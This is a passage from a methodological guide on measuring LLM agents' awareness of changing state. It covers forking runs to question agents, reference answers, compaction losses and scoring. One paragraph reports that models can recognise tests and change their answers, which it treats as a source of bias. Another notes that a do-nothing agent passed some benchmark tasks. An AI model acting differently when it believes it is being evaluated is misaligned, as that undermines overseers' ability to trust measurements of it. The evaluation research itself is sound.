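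Facts that other people or programs change test whether the agent recognizes that an old reading may be out of date. Processes that progress without the agent test whether it can keep track of time. If a 400-gigabyte copy started at 1:10 and runs at 2 gigabytes a minute, the agent can work out that it will end at about 4:30. But if the transcript contains no times, a wrong answer mostly reflects a flaw in the harness. Facts that the agent has never observed test whether it admits that it doesn't know or assumes a plausible default.

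If none of the facts in a test has changed since the agent last saw them, a short program that repeats the last recorded value gets every level 1 answer right. So does an agent that believes nothing ever changes, while an agent that sensibly doubts its old reading of the lock loses marks. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents by scoring the final state of a database, had a similar flaw. In some of its tasks the database should stay unchanged, for example when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

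A test in which every fact has changed has the opposite flaw, since it rewards an agent that distrusts everything it has read. The researcher should mix changed and unchanged facts, and run three simple programs through the test before any agent takes it: one that repeats the last value, one that always assumes a change, and one that does nothing. Yuan and colleagues automate part of this by accepting a task only if a program that submits immediately scores zero and a reference solution gets full marks without breaking a safety rule.

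The share of facts that change during the test also affects the results. If half the facts change in the test but only one in fifty changes in the agent's normal work, an agent with sensible expectations will seem too slow to suspect changes. The researcher should either match the normal rate or tell the agent the test's rate. Values that change and then change back can also hide errors. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, counts an answer as correct if it matches the value at the time of the question. If a colleague takes a lock at step 20 and releases it at step 50, an agent that noticed neither event will still correctly answer at step 60 that the lock is free. Asking at step 30 as well would expose the error.

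### Hidden truth and the reference answer

The researcher can compare an agent's answer with the hidden truth, which is the actual state of the environment when the agent is asked, or with the reference answer, which is the best answer that the agent's observations support. In the lock example, the hidden truth at step 60 is "the colleague holds it" and the reference answer is "probably held, about 64%".

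Suppose two agents both answer at step 60 that the lock is "free". One had no sign that anything had changed, while the other had read a message in the team's chat saying that the colleague had taken the lock. Both answers are equally wrong when scored against the hidden truth. But the reference answer for the agent that read the message is "the colleague holds it", so only that agent contradicted its own evidence. The other agent was too sure of an old reading, which calls for a different remedy.

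The hidden truth also limits the score an agent can achieve. If the agent must answer "free" or "held" at step 60, even the best possible reasoner says "held" and is wrong in 36 runs out of 100. An agent that scores 60% on such questions is close to the maximum of 64%, but a researcher who expects 100% would think it mediocre. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) object on similar grounds to comparing agents with a reference policy that can read hidden information, because the shortfall then combines what the agent did not know with what it knew but did not act on.

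An agent that never looks at anything can match the reference answer perfectly. If it has never read the lock's status, "I don't know" is the best answer its observations support, even though it could have found out with one command. So the hidden truth is the better standard for deciding whether an agent and its tools are safe to use, or whether more frequent checks make its beliefs more accurate. Song and Cai use it to study more frequent checks, measuring the share of an agent's stored beliefs that match the environment at the end of a run. The reference answer is the better standard for judging how well the agent reasons from what it has seen. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a training method that uses something close to both standards. A judge model scores whether the agent's stated beliefs are true, using a description of the hidden state that the agent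 never sees, and separately scores whether they incorporate the latest observation.

Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary, which may drop facts the agent observed. The researcher can compute the reference answer from everything the agent has seen, which counts those dropped facts against it, or from only the current context, which doesn't. Scoring the agent against both answers shows how much of the error comes from the summary and how much from the model's reading of what remained.

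### Computing a reference answer

The simplest method is logical entailment. The researcher writes down the facts in the transcript and the rules that connect them, and a program works out what must follow. If the transcript shows that the backup ended at two o'clock, and the rules state that a finished backup stays finished, the reference answer is "finished". If neither a statement nor its opposite follows, the answer is "unknown". The AISA system worked in much this way. It stored facts in a graph and, according to the EU's research database CORDIS, connected the graph to Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Entailment works well for facts that never change and for the effects of the agent's own actions. It is too strict for the lock, where the program can only return "unknown" even though the agent's observations support a more informative answer.

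Another method is to script the events in advance and replay them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes its correct answers this way. Replaying every event up to the question gives the hidden truth. For the reference answer, the researcher replays only the events that the agent saw. But in the lock example, the visible events end with the reading at step 10, so a simple replay returns "free", which is the wrong answer the test should catch. The script therefore has to mark which facts other people can change, and the replay has to treat old values of those facts as uncertain.

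A probability filter handles this uncertainty by applying the belief update at every step, using only the agent's observations. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps such a filter outside the language model, as a list of possible hidden states and their probabilities, so that an operator can inspect it at every decision. The filter requires an estimate of how often things change, and a modest error in that rate can change which answer is most probable. If the chance that someone takes the lock is 1% per step instead of 2%, the probability that it is still free at step 60 rises from 0.36 to 0.61, and at 4% it falls to 0.13. The agent may not know the rate precisely. In *STOCKTAKE*, the filters get the same observations as the agent but use exact rates, which the agent receives only as a rough description. To avoid penalising an agent for not knowing the rate, a researcher can state it in the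 task instructions or accept any answer that a reasonable range of rates would support.

### Where the truth comes from

All these methods depend on records of what happened, and those records can be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had done the task or because the task was impossible. The error rate varied with the source of truth. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 that relied on database records, 10 among 57 that relied on the final state of a virtual machine, and 5 among 23 that compared an answer from the open web with a stored one. These samples are small, and finding no errors in 24 verdicts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The audit also covered only failures, so it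 could not find undeserved passes. Still, freeze questions scored against the same sources could be mis-scored in similar ways.

Simulators are the most convenient source, because they hold the complete state and the researcher can copy it at the freeze. They are unreliable when their rules don't match the real system, or when the simulated machine lacks something the task needs. One task in Dong and colleagues' audit required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Yuan and colleagues guard against wrong rules by tracing each rule to a clause in the aircraft's handbook.

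Databases give a definite value for each record, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's database comparison as unambiguous. But a record shows only what someone or something wrote in it. The database agent's backup record may read "finished" even though the file is corrupt. A database that keeps only the latest values cannot show what was true at step 60 once the run has reached step 200, so the researcher needs a dated history of changes.

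When events are scripted, the researcher decides what is true, as long as the agent's actions don't interfere with the script. If the script has the colleague taking the lock at step 31 but the agent takes it at step 29, the scripted answer is wrong from then on. Gaia2 can schedule events relative to other events as well as at fixed times, which helps a designer avoid some of these clashes. A language model that turns the script into natural dialogue may also leave out a fact that the answer depends on, so Fan and colleagues automatically check that each of these facts is included.

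Logs of real systems are the most realistic source of ground truth but the least complete. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from records of agents at work, such as a scheduled job in which an agent checks three stock prices and its scripts keep failing. These logs contain only what someone set up to be recorded, entries can arrive late, and two machines' clocks may disagree about the order of events. Hildebrandt notes that ground truth is available in simulation but difficult to establish in operations. Green, Armstrong and Mantua, in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, also stress that testers need accurate data on what happened, either during the event or soon after it. On a live system, the researcher can have a separate program read the lock, the disk and the copy job at the moment of the freeze. The researcher can then drop any question whose answer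 changed while the program was reading.

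## Stopping an agent and asking it

SAGAT has to stop the simulation because a pilot cannot fly and answer questions at the same time. An agent can keep working because its model's only information about the run is what the harness sends with each request. A researcher can copy everything the model would receive at step 60, for example, and question that copy, called a fork, without affecting the original run.

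### Forking the run

The researcher first chooses the steps at which to ask questions. At each one, the researcher saves the run, asks each question in a separate copy, records the answer alongside the true hidden state at that step, and deletes the copies. The original run then continues, and its transcript contains none of the questions.

Asking at random steps shows how accurate the agent's picture usually is. But few random steps fall soon after a change, so the researcher should also plant changes and ask just before each one, just after it and some time later. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to plant changes so that their effects can be compared fairly. It stops a coding agent at one of nine points in a task, saves the agent's history, files, tools, settings and counters, and restores the saved state twice. One copy continues as before, and the other receives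 a change, such as a colleague's edit or a lock that now belongs to someone else. The paper scores whether each copy finishes the task, but the same design works for questions put to a stopped agent.

Suppose the colleague takes the maintenance lock at step 31 in one copy of the database run and not in the other. Until the agent reads something that differs between the copies, its answers about the lock should differ only by chance. If a write then fails in the first copy because of the lock, the difference between the answers shows how much the agent learned from the failure.

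How much of the agent a researcher must copy depends on what the copy is allowed to do. If it can only answer questions, the transcript, model, settings and tool descriptions are enough. The harness should also stay the same, because *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one model can form different beliefs about the same task when harnesses show it different evidence.

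If the copy may run commands, the researcher must copy the environment as well. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that copies files, running processes and the remote services the agent has affected. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves the state while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent loses almost no time, and can start many copies from one saved point. A restored environment can still differ from the original. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes network connections when it restores a copy, and it cannot guarantee identical behaviour if outside services are involved. To detect such differences, *SecondChance* (2026) compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with the saved ones before the model may act.

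Copying an agent does not undo what it has already done to the outside world. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a laptop for a school. Returning the agent to an earlier point does not erase the payment. Copies of the database agent should have read-only access or work on a simulated company, because otherwise one of them might switch the real customers to the new server.

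### What forking solves, and what to do without it

With forks, Endsley's limits on questions and freezes are unnecessary, because a copy doesn't get tired and never sees another copy's questions. A researcher can ask the whole list at every step, and can also put the same question to twenty copies at one step. If 14 copies answer "free" and six answer "held", a single answer would have hidden how unsettled the agent's picture was. But all twenty copies come from one run, so their answers are little evidence of how the agent would do on another migration.

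The main drawback is that the model has to process the transcript again for every question. Asking ten questions at each of twenty steps, with a transcript of 100,000 tokens, means processing 20 million tokens. The server can reuse much of the computation because the prompts begin with the same text.

Sometimes a run can't be forked, for instance because a vendor's harness doesn't allow it. The simplest substitute is to end the run after the question, which requires a new run for each stopping point. If the run continues instead, the questions and answers stay in its transcript and are likely to change what the agent does next. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) had agents in simulated households and science labs predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what they saw, and write down an updated picture. With the model DeepSeek V3.2, success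 rates rose in every comparison, by 0.7 to 8 percentage points. A single question requires less of the agent, so it probably disturbs the run less, but it could still remind the agent to check something, such as a lock.

To measure the disturbance, the researcher should randomly assign runs to a questioned or an unquestioned group. This takes many runs, because two runs of the same agent differ even without questions. *RippleCP* (2026) compared matched runs of coding agents without controlling the model's randomness and found that the difference within a pair could change sign. Its method repeats unstable comparisons rather than discarding them. A researcher needs about 350 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%. The number of times the agent checks the facts in the questions is likely to be a more sensitive measure, because questions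 can affect checking without affecting success.

Evaluators can also make the question part of the task. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) put an evaluator into a simulated family as one of its members, where it talked to the other characters and created situations to test them. It gathered enough evidence for a verdict on 92% of the criteria, compared with 54% and 56% for two judges that only read logs. Its verdicts on memory, though, matched human ones only a third of the time. For the database agent, a simulated colleague could ask in the team's chat whether the lock is free. This looks natural, but the agent may check the lock before it replies, and the rest of the run is no longer the one that would have happened without the question.

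### What corresponds to blanking the displays

A pilot sees the current state on the cockpit displays but has to remember earlier states. An agent's transcript is a record of old displays, which the model rereads at every step. If the transcript stays readable during a freeze, the agent has much more to work from than a pilot would, but it can't see from the transcript who holds the lock now. The researcher has three reasonable choices.

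In the first setup, the copy keeps the full transcript but cannot use its tools. Its answers show whether the agent can work out the current state from everything it has seen. Forgetting cannot explain a wrong answer, although the model may overlook a line in a long transcript.

The second choice is to leave the copy only the agent's own notes or a compacted summary. This comes closest to SAGAT and shows which facts the agent carried forward. Any summary of limited length eventually drops something. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. Once there are too many outcomes to fit in the summary, some must be lost, and summarizing the summary loses more. A badly timed summary can also lose facts. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a case where summarizing at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and erased four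 facts it had already verified, so it had to guess.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such losses matter in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, replaced its history partway through with a summary about a tenth as long, and let it continue with no more steps than the original run had needed. Success fell to 56.7% on average across the twelve models that wrote the summaries, and to 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. Because of the step limit, an agent that could have recovered by repeating some work often counts as a failure.

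The results also depended on where the facts were. In web searches, where the evidence was only in the transcript, the success rate was 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, the rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, partly because the agent could read its earlier work in the files. With neither the history nor a summary, the agent still finished 66.7% of the programming tasks from the quarter mark. So a researcher using this condition should record, for each fact, whether the agent could recover it with a command.

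Summaries can distort facts as well as omit them. Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary left out something critical. Summaries that presented an open question as settled were more common when the agent stopped too early (56.7%) than when it ran out of steps (46.0%). These are only associations, but they make sense. The database agent will probably check the lock if the summary doesn't mention it, but has no reason to if the summary says "lock confirmed free".

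The third choice is to let the copy keep its context and use its tools, and to measure its effort, as SPAM does with response times. For a model, it is better to count the checks and tokens it uses before answering, because response time depends on how busy the server is. The researcher can also charge the agent for checking, as in Deb and Krishnan's supply-chain simulation, where agents can pay $30 to learn the true state of a canal and $25 to learn that of a supplier. An agent that answers correctly at once has a good picture, and one that answers correctly after a single check knows where to look. But the question prompts the agent to look, so this condition doesn't show whether it would have looked otherwise.

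Suppose the database agent has reached step 60. Its transcript contains a reading from step 10 showing that the lock was free, a log showing that the backup ended at 2:00, and the user's request at step 22 to keep the old copy until Friday. The colleague took the lock at step 31, but the transcript doesn't show this. A summary made at step 60 reads "Lock free, backup ended 2:00, copy job running." The table gives the best answer available in each condition.

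| Question at step 60 | Full transcript, no tools | Summary only, no tools | Full transcript and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the maintenance lock? | Probably the colleague (about 64%) | Cannot be known; it was free at some earlier time | The colleague, after one check |
| When did the backup end? | 2:00 | 2:00 | 2:00, without a check |
| May the agent delete the old copy today? | No | Nothing in the summary forbids it | No, without a check |

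An agent that answers "free" when given the full transcript has ignored how long ago it checked the lock. If it answers "probably held" with the transcript but "free" with the summary, the error comes from the summary, which left out when the agent saw the lock, and better summarising instructions might help. The most worrying result is an agent that has tools available but answers "free" without checking, because one command would have exposed the mistake. The last row shows a loss that the agent may never repair, since it can look up the lock again but no command on the servers will recover the user's message.

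The summary doesn't always do worse. In a follow-up with five systems, Huang and colleagues first told the agents that something had changed, then also showed them the current state, and then also removed the dialogue from before the change. Removing the old dialogue helped more than either of the other steps in four of the five systems. A transcript full of outdated readings can mislead an agent that would do well with a short, current record.

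To explain or predict what an agent does next, it is best to question it with the context it will have when it acts, which is the full transcript at most steps and the summary just after a compaction. Forcing a summary at step 60 of a run that would not have compacted until step 200 tests how well the agent would cope with compaction, but reveals little about its picture at step 60. To find out what the agent lost in a compaction, the researcher can ask the same questions just before and just after one that occurs naturally. According to *Slipstream* (2026), such compactions are common because agent systems compact well before the context is full.

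### Whether the agent already had the picture

A correct answer may describe a picture the agent was already using or one it built only when asked. Human studies have the same problem, but it is harder with agents because the model recomputes so much at every step.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models short texts about objects being put into, taken out of or moved between seven boxes. Each text ended with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers then trained activation probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. In the model CodeLlama-13B, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But they predicted which box an object was in less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.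 The model seems to have gathered the information it needed about one box when the question appeared, without keeping an up-to-date list of what was in all seven.

These were older open models answering without written reasoning, and a simple classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. By contrast, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found belief states represented in models' activations while they read. Researchers also disagree about whether a model has an answer before it starts to reason in writing. Kudo and colleagues concluded that it works out the answer as it writes, but a re-test in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found the evidence unclear at both places it examined before the reasoning began.

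Models seem especially prone to losing information between turns if they have not written it down. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) also documents this weakness. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to choose one of ten numbers secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the dialogue and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen. GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game, even with randomness in its replies set to zero. The models kept to their choice only if it was written in the context. These results may not apply to newer models, or to state such as whether a door is locked, which leaves evidence to reason from as a secret choice does not. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent keeps a picture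 of unobserved state between steps beyond what is in its text.

So for most purposes it is more useful to ask whether the agent would form the same picture when it chooses its next action. To help answer this, the researcher can ask one copy to answer immediately, let a second reason about as much as the agent normally does before acting, and let a third reason without a limit. Suppose the first two say the lock is free, while the third works out that fifty steps have passed and says the lock is probably held. The evidence was in the transcript, but the agent would probably not have used it before overwriting the database. The second copy's answer is the one to report as the agent's picture, because an immediate answer can underrate an agent that normally reasons before it acts, and unlimited reasoning can overrate one that doesn't.

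### Question formats

A closed question with a list of answers is easy to score, but the list gives information away. If the options for the lock are "free", "held by the colleague" and "held by the backup program", the agent learns that the backup program can take the lock. *Theory of Space*, a test in which agents explore rooms, uses open questions to reduce this kind of leak, and also asks for a full map at every step (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). An open answer needs a person or a second model to score it, and a vague one such as "the lock should be fine" is hard to score even then.

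An agent cannot know some facts from what it has seen, so "cannot be known" should be an accepted answer, unlike in SAGAT, where people have to guess. An agent could give that answer every time to be safe, so plenty of the questions must be about facts it has evidence for. It also helps to ask a second copy of the agent for its best guess.

Asking for a probability gives the most detail, since the researcher can compare the agent's number with the 64% that its evidence supports. However, the stated number may differ from how often copies of the agent give each answer. If the agent states 90% for "free" but only 12 of 20 copies say "free", the stated number is a poor guide to what the agent will act on. The agent can instead express its confidence in words. The seven labels that Singh and colleagues use, from "confirmed" to "unknown", became more accurate over an episode, while the share of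 "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. That system was trained to use the labels, though, and an ordinary agent may use "probable" more loosely.

A full map or state record covers every fact at once and can reveal contradictions, such as a lock listed as both free and held by the colleague. But it is long, and some errors will come from filling in the form rather than from the agent's picture of the state. The record should also stay in the fork, because an agent that writes it in the live run can read it at the next step and remember more than it would have without the test.

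For most facts, a short open question with permission to answer "cannot be known" is a good default. Asking a closed version in a separate copy then shows whether the options changed the answer. Each copy should get only one question, as with the paired questions in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), because a question about the colleague's plans could give away the answer to one about the lock.

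### Grading what the agent writes anyway

Many agents explain their actions as they go, so a researcher can look in those explanations for the agent's picture of the unobserved state without asking it anything. In Deb and Krishnan's simulation, the agent manages a company's stock for 26 weeks and must write a rationale for each weekly order. A second model, which can't see the true state, reads each rationale and marks which of six possible problems the agent says it has that week. Problems the agent mentions only to rule out don't count.

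In a sample the researchers checked by hand, all ten problems that the grader had marked as detected were in the text, and nine of the ten it had marked as missing were absent. A second grading model agreed with the first on 89% of the labels that mattered for the results. These checks are small, but they suggest that a model can do this kind of grading when the list of facts is short and fixed.

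The method tends to understate what the agent knows. An agent may be tracking a problem that it has no reason to mention, so Deb and Krishnan treat the stated belief as a lower bound. If the database agent writes only about disk space at step 60, it may know who holds the lock, be relying on the old reading, or have stopped tracking the lock. A freeze question in a fork of the same step can distinguish these cases, and asking it at a sample of steps would show how much the rationales leave out.

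Graders can also read too much into a text. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had people and language models read transcripts of conversation between two members of a search team and infer what each believed. They compared the results with annotations by people who had also seen video. An inferred account could omit beliefs, include false beliefs, or include beliefs that the evidence didn't support. The models made systematic errors about where things were and about hesitant or garbled speech. Grading works better when the rationale states the fact explicitly than when the grader has to infer it.

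### Leading questions and recognisable tests

"Is the lock still free?" invites a yes, and "Has your colleague released the lock yet?" tells the agent that the colleague had it. Wang and colleagues try to correct for wording. They add a yes-or-no question to the agent's history and read the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. They then ask the same question with an empty history and subtract:

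$$\beta(h,q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset,q)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $q$ is the question, $\emptyset$ is the empty history and $\ell$ is the model's score for a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" leads by 1.5 with the history and by 2.0 without it, the corrected value is −0.5, so the history has moved the model towards "no".

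The correction can remove too much. With no history, a model may favour "yes" because most locks are free most of the time, and that sensible expectation is part of its picture. The correction also requires access to the scores, which many providers don't give. A simpler test is to ask some copies of the agent "Is the lock free?" and others "Is the lock held?" If 80% of each group say yes, the wording has more influence than anything the agent has read about the lock.

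An agent may also answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *AI Awareness*, Li and colleagues report that leading models can distinguish being tested from serving users, and adjust their responses. A sudden question about the lock's status, with instructions to answer in a fixed format, looks nothing like ordinary work. An agent that takes it for a test may search its transcript more carefully than it would before its next command, which would make its picture seem more accurate than it is. Forking the run keeps the question from affecting the original, but the fork's answer can still be distorted in this way.

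The researcher can word the question as an ordinary message from the user or a colleague, and compare the answers with those given to an openly artificial version. If the answers differ, the natural wording probably better reflects how the agent normally works. But the natural wording also introduces a bias, because a colleague who asks about a lock probably wants to use it, and a sensible agent will treat that as evidence about the lock's state.

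## Scoring the answers

Suppose a researcher asks the database agent 100 freeze questions and compares its answers with the hidden truth. Sixty of the questions are about facts that have not changed since the agent last saw them, and 40 are about facts that have.

| | Right | Stale | Otherwise wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts | 57 | – | 3 | 60 |
| Changed facts | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
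| All | 75 | 17 | 8 | 100 |

The agent scored 75% overall but got only 45% right on questions about what had changed. A program that always answers "as before" would score 60% overall without detecting any changes.

With fewer changes, the total would be even more misleading. If only one fact in fifty had changed, an agent with the same two accuracies (95% and 45%) would score 94%, while the program would score 98%. So the researcher should report the two accuracies separately. If a single number is necessary, the researcher can use their unweighted average, which doesn't depend on the share of facts that changed. That average is 70% for the agent and 50% for the program.

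### Finding where the errors are

Accuracy by level is the traditional breakdown, but it can mislead when some levels have a larger share of questions about changed facts. Suppose the agent got 42 of 50 level 1 questions right (84%), 21 of 30 at level 2 (70%) and 12 of 20 at level 3 (60%). It would seem to perceive much better than it projects. If 16 of the level 1 questions, 12 at level 2 and 12 at level 3 were about changed facts, then accuracy of 95% on unchanged facts and 45% on changed ones would by itself produce scores of 79%, 75% and 65%. The choice of questions would account for more than half of the gap between levels 1 and 3.

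Splitting the 40 changed facts by what changed them is often more useful:

| What changed the fact | Right | Stale | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Other people or programs | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| A process running by itself | 4 | 6 | 2 |

This agent tracks the effects of its own commands but rarely accounts for changes others may have made, so it would benefit most from checking the lock more often.

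The researcher can also group the answers by the number of steps since the agent last observed the fact. Older readings are more often out of date, so accuracy would fall as readings age even for an agent that never forgets. It is therefore best to do this separately for facts that have changed since the agent observed them and facts that have not. Falling accuracy on the unchanged facts suggests that the agent is losing or doubting what it read.

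### Stale answers and needless updates

Stale answers make up 68% of the agent's errors (17 of 25), 77% of its errors on changed facts, and 43% of all its answers about changed facts, so a "stale rate" is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated.

A system can also get a low stale rate by rarely answering. Fan and colleagues, who sort answers into current, superseded (stale) and other, tested a memory system called LightMem on 322 questions. With one model, LightMem gave the stale answer to 14.9% of them, compared with 64.0% when the same model had the whole conversation. But LightMem gave a recognisable answer to only 52 questions, and about 48 of those answers (92%) were stale. When the model had the whole conversation, about 80% of its recognisable answers were stale.

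The opposite error is over-updating, in which the agent stops believing a fact that is still true. The database agent might decide that last night's backup no longer counts and start another. Three of its 60 answers about unchanged facts may be over-updates, so the rate is at most 5%. To check, the researcher can look at earlier forks. If the agent had the fact right in one of them, it over-updated, but if it never had the fact right, it probably misread something.

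Preventing stale answers can increase over-updating. Fan and colleagues built a memory system that marks a fact as doubtful when another fact it depends on changes. This helped with the cases it was meant for, but it lowered the score by 12.5 percentage points on long conversations in which the old answer was still correct.

### Delay

An agent may register a change too late for it to be useful. Delay is the number of steps between the change becoming visible in the transcript and the agent's answers reflecting it. Suppose the colleague takes the lock at step 31, and at step 40 a write fails with a message that names the colleague as the holder. In forks made at every fifth step, the agent answers "free" up to step 50 and "held by the colleague" from step 55, so its delay is between 11 and 15 steps. Counting from step 31 would add nine steps in which the agent had no evidence of the change.

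If a run ends before the agent registers the change, the researcher knows only that the delay was longer than the number of steps left after the change. Leaving out such runs would remove the slowest cases and make the agent look quicker than it is. The researcher can include them when calculating the median delay, as long as the agent registered the change in more than half of the runs.

The researcher should measure delay only for facts that the agent had correct before the change. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, followed this rule in an experiment where volunteers used feedback to work out which abstract pictures belonged to a category. The category changed without warning after 52 of the 104 pictures. The analysis excluded anyone who had not learned the first category, because they had no awareness of it to lose.

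### Scoring stated probabilities

If the agent states probabilities, marking each answer right or wrong wastes information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the agent gave to statement $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A score of 0 is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Some papers add the squared errors for both possible answers, "free" and "held", which doubles every score.

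In the lock example, the agent's evidence at step 60 supports a probability of 0.36 that the lock is free. An agent that is 95% sure it is free can expect a score of 0.36 × 0.05² + 0.64 × 0.95², or about 0.58. The best possible answer, 36%, can expect 0.36 × 0.64² + 0.64 × 0.36², or about 0.23. In general, if the right probability is $p$ and the agent states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

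The first term is the uncertainty that no agent could remove without another check, and the second is the agent's own error. The overconfident agent's 0.58 is the sum of 0.23 from the first term and 0.35 from the second. If the researcher can compute $p$, averaging only the second term gives a fairer measure of the agent's reasoning.

Squaring the differences gives the agent a reason to be honest, because its expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when it states the probability it believes. With unsquared differences, an agent that believed the probability was 36% would do best by stating 0%.

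Singh and colleagues report that the Brier score of their agent's beliefs improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. The final score is above the 0.25 expected from chance, although they describe it as below. This may be partly because they converted the label "unknown" to a probability of zero, so an agent that labeled a true statement "unknown" got the worst possible score. The improvement during the episode is still informative, though part of it may come from the agent using "unknown" less often.

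Calibration measures only whether an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the statements it calls 90% likely should be true. A perfectly calibrated agent can still be useless. If half the locks in a test are free, giving every lock a 50% chance of being free is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one lock from another. A simple summary of calibration is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so an agent that is 90% confident on average and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. This difference can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence about locks and underconfidence about backups.

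The researcher can also score how far beliefs move. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B stated during poker games with calculated probabilities. The model gave very weak hands a 17% probability where the calculation gave 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). This was an older model, but the same comparison would work equally well for the database agent, for instance when it reads the slow status page.

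### Guessing and the habit of saying yes

On a true-or-false question, an agent that knows nothing is right half the time. The usual correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and rescales the rest:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The firefighters in *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* judged 68% of statements about a simulated emergency correctly. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing and dividing by one half gives a corrected score of 36%. The division also doubles the margin of error, so the correction doesn't make a noisy test more precise. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no questions probably made their scores noisier than a mix of formats would have.

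The formula assumes random guesses, but an agent that doesn't know a fact will usually choose a plausible value. Putting the same questions to the model without the transcript gives a better measure of the guessing rate. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, took a similar precaution with people. Outsiders judged from the wording alone whether each statement was likely to be true, and he rewrote the statements whose wording revealed the answer.

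McGuinness also shows that a team can seem knowledgeable because it tends to answer "true". He put true and false statements to five national teams in a military exercise. One team accepted 81% of the true statements, while the others averaged 68%. But it accepted 45% of the false ones, more than any other team, and all five teams got about 71% right overall.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, from response bias, the readiness to say "true". The usual measure of sensitivity is

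$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The five teams' averages ranged only from 1.1 to 1.3.

Each of the database agent's answers also implies a judgement about whether the fact has changed. The agent departed from the old value on 23 of the 40 changed facts (a hit rate of 57.5%) and on three of the 60 unchanged facts (a false-alarm rate of 5%). Its sensitivity, $d'$, is 0.19 + 1.64, or about 1.8, and it leans strongly towards "no change". An agent with the same sensitivity and no lean would notice about 33 of the 40 changes and raise about 11 false alarms. Telling the agent to be more suspicious might therefore catch ten more changes but raise eight more false alarms. To catch more changes without extra false alarms, it would need better evidence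 or better reasoning.

Calculating $d'$ assumes that the evidence for both kinds of fact follows normal curves of equal width, and it fails if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Edgar and colleagues prefer a related measure, $A'$, which works with perfect scores and is more robust when there are few statements. Even so, they consider 20 statements the absolute minimum.

### Weighting by consequence

Song and Cai count every belief equally when they score accuracy, although they use importance weights to decide what an agent should check. A mistake about the database version therefore lowers the score as much as a mistake about which copy is live. Edgar and colleagues had a senior fire officer write down the consequences of a wrong answer to each of 42 statements about a factory fire. Two firefighters then rated how important each right answer was, from 0 to 10. The researchers dropped ten statements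 because the ratings were low or too far apart. They dropped another because only about 10% of people got it right, well below the guessing rate, which suggests its wording was at fault.

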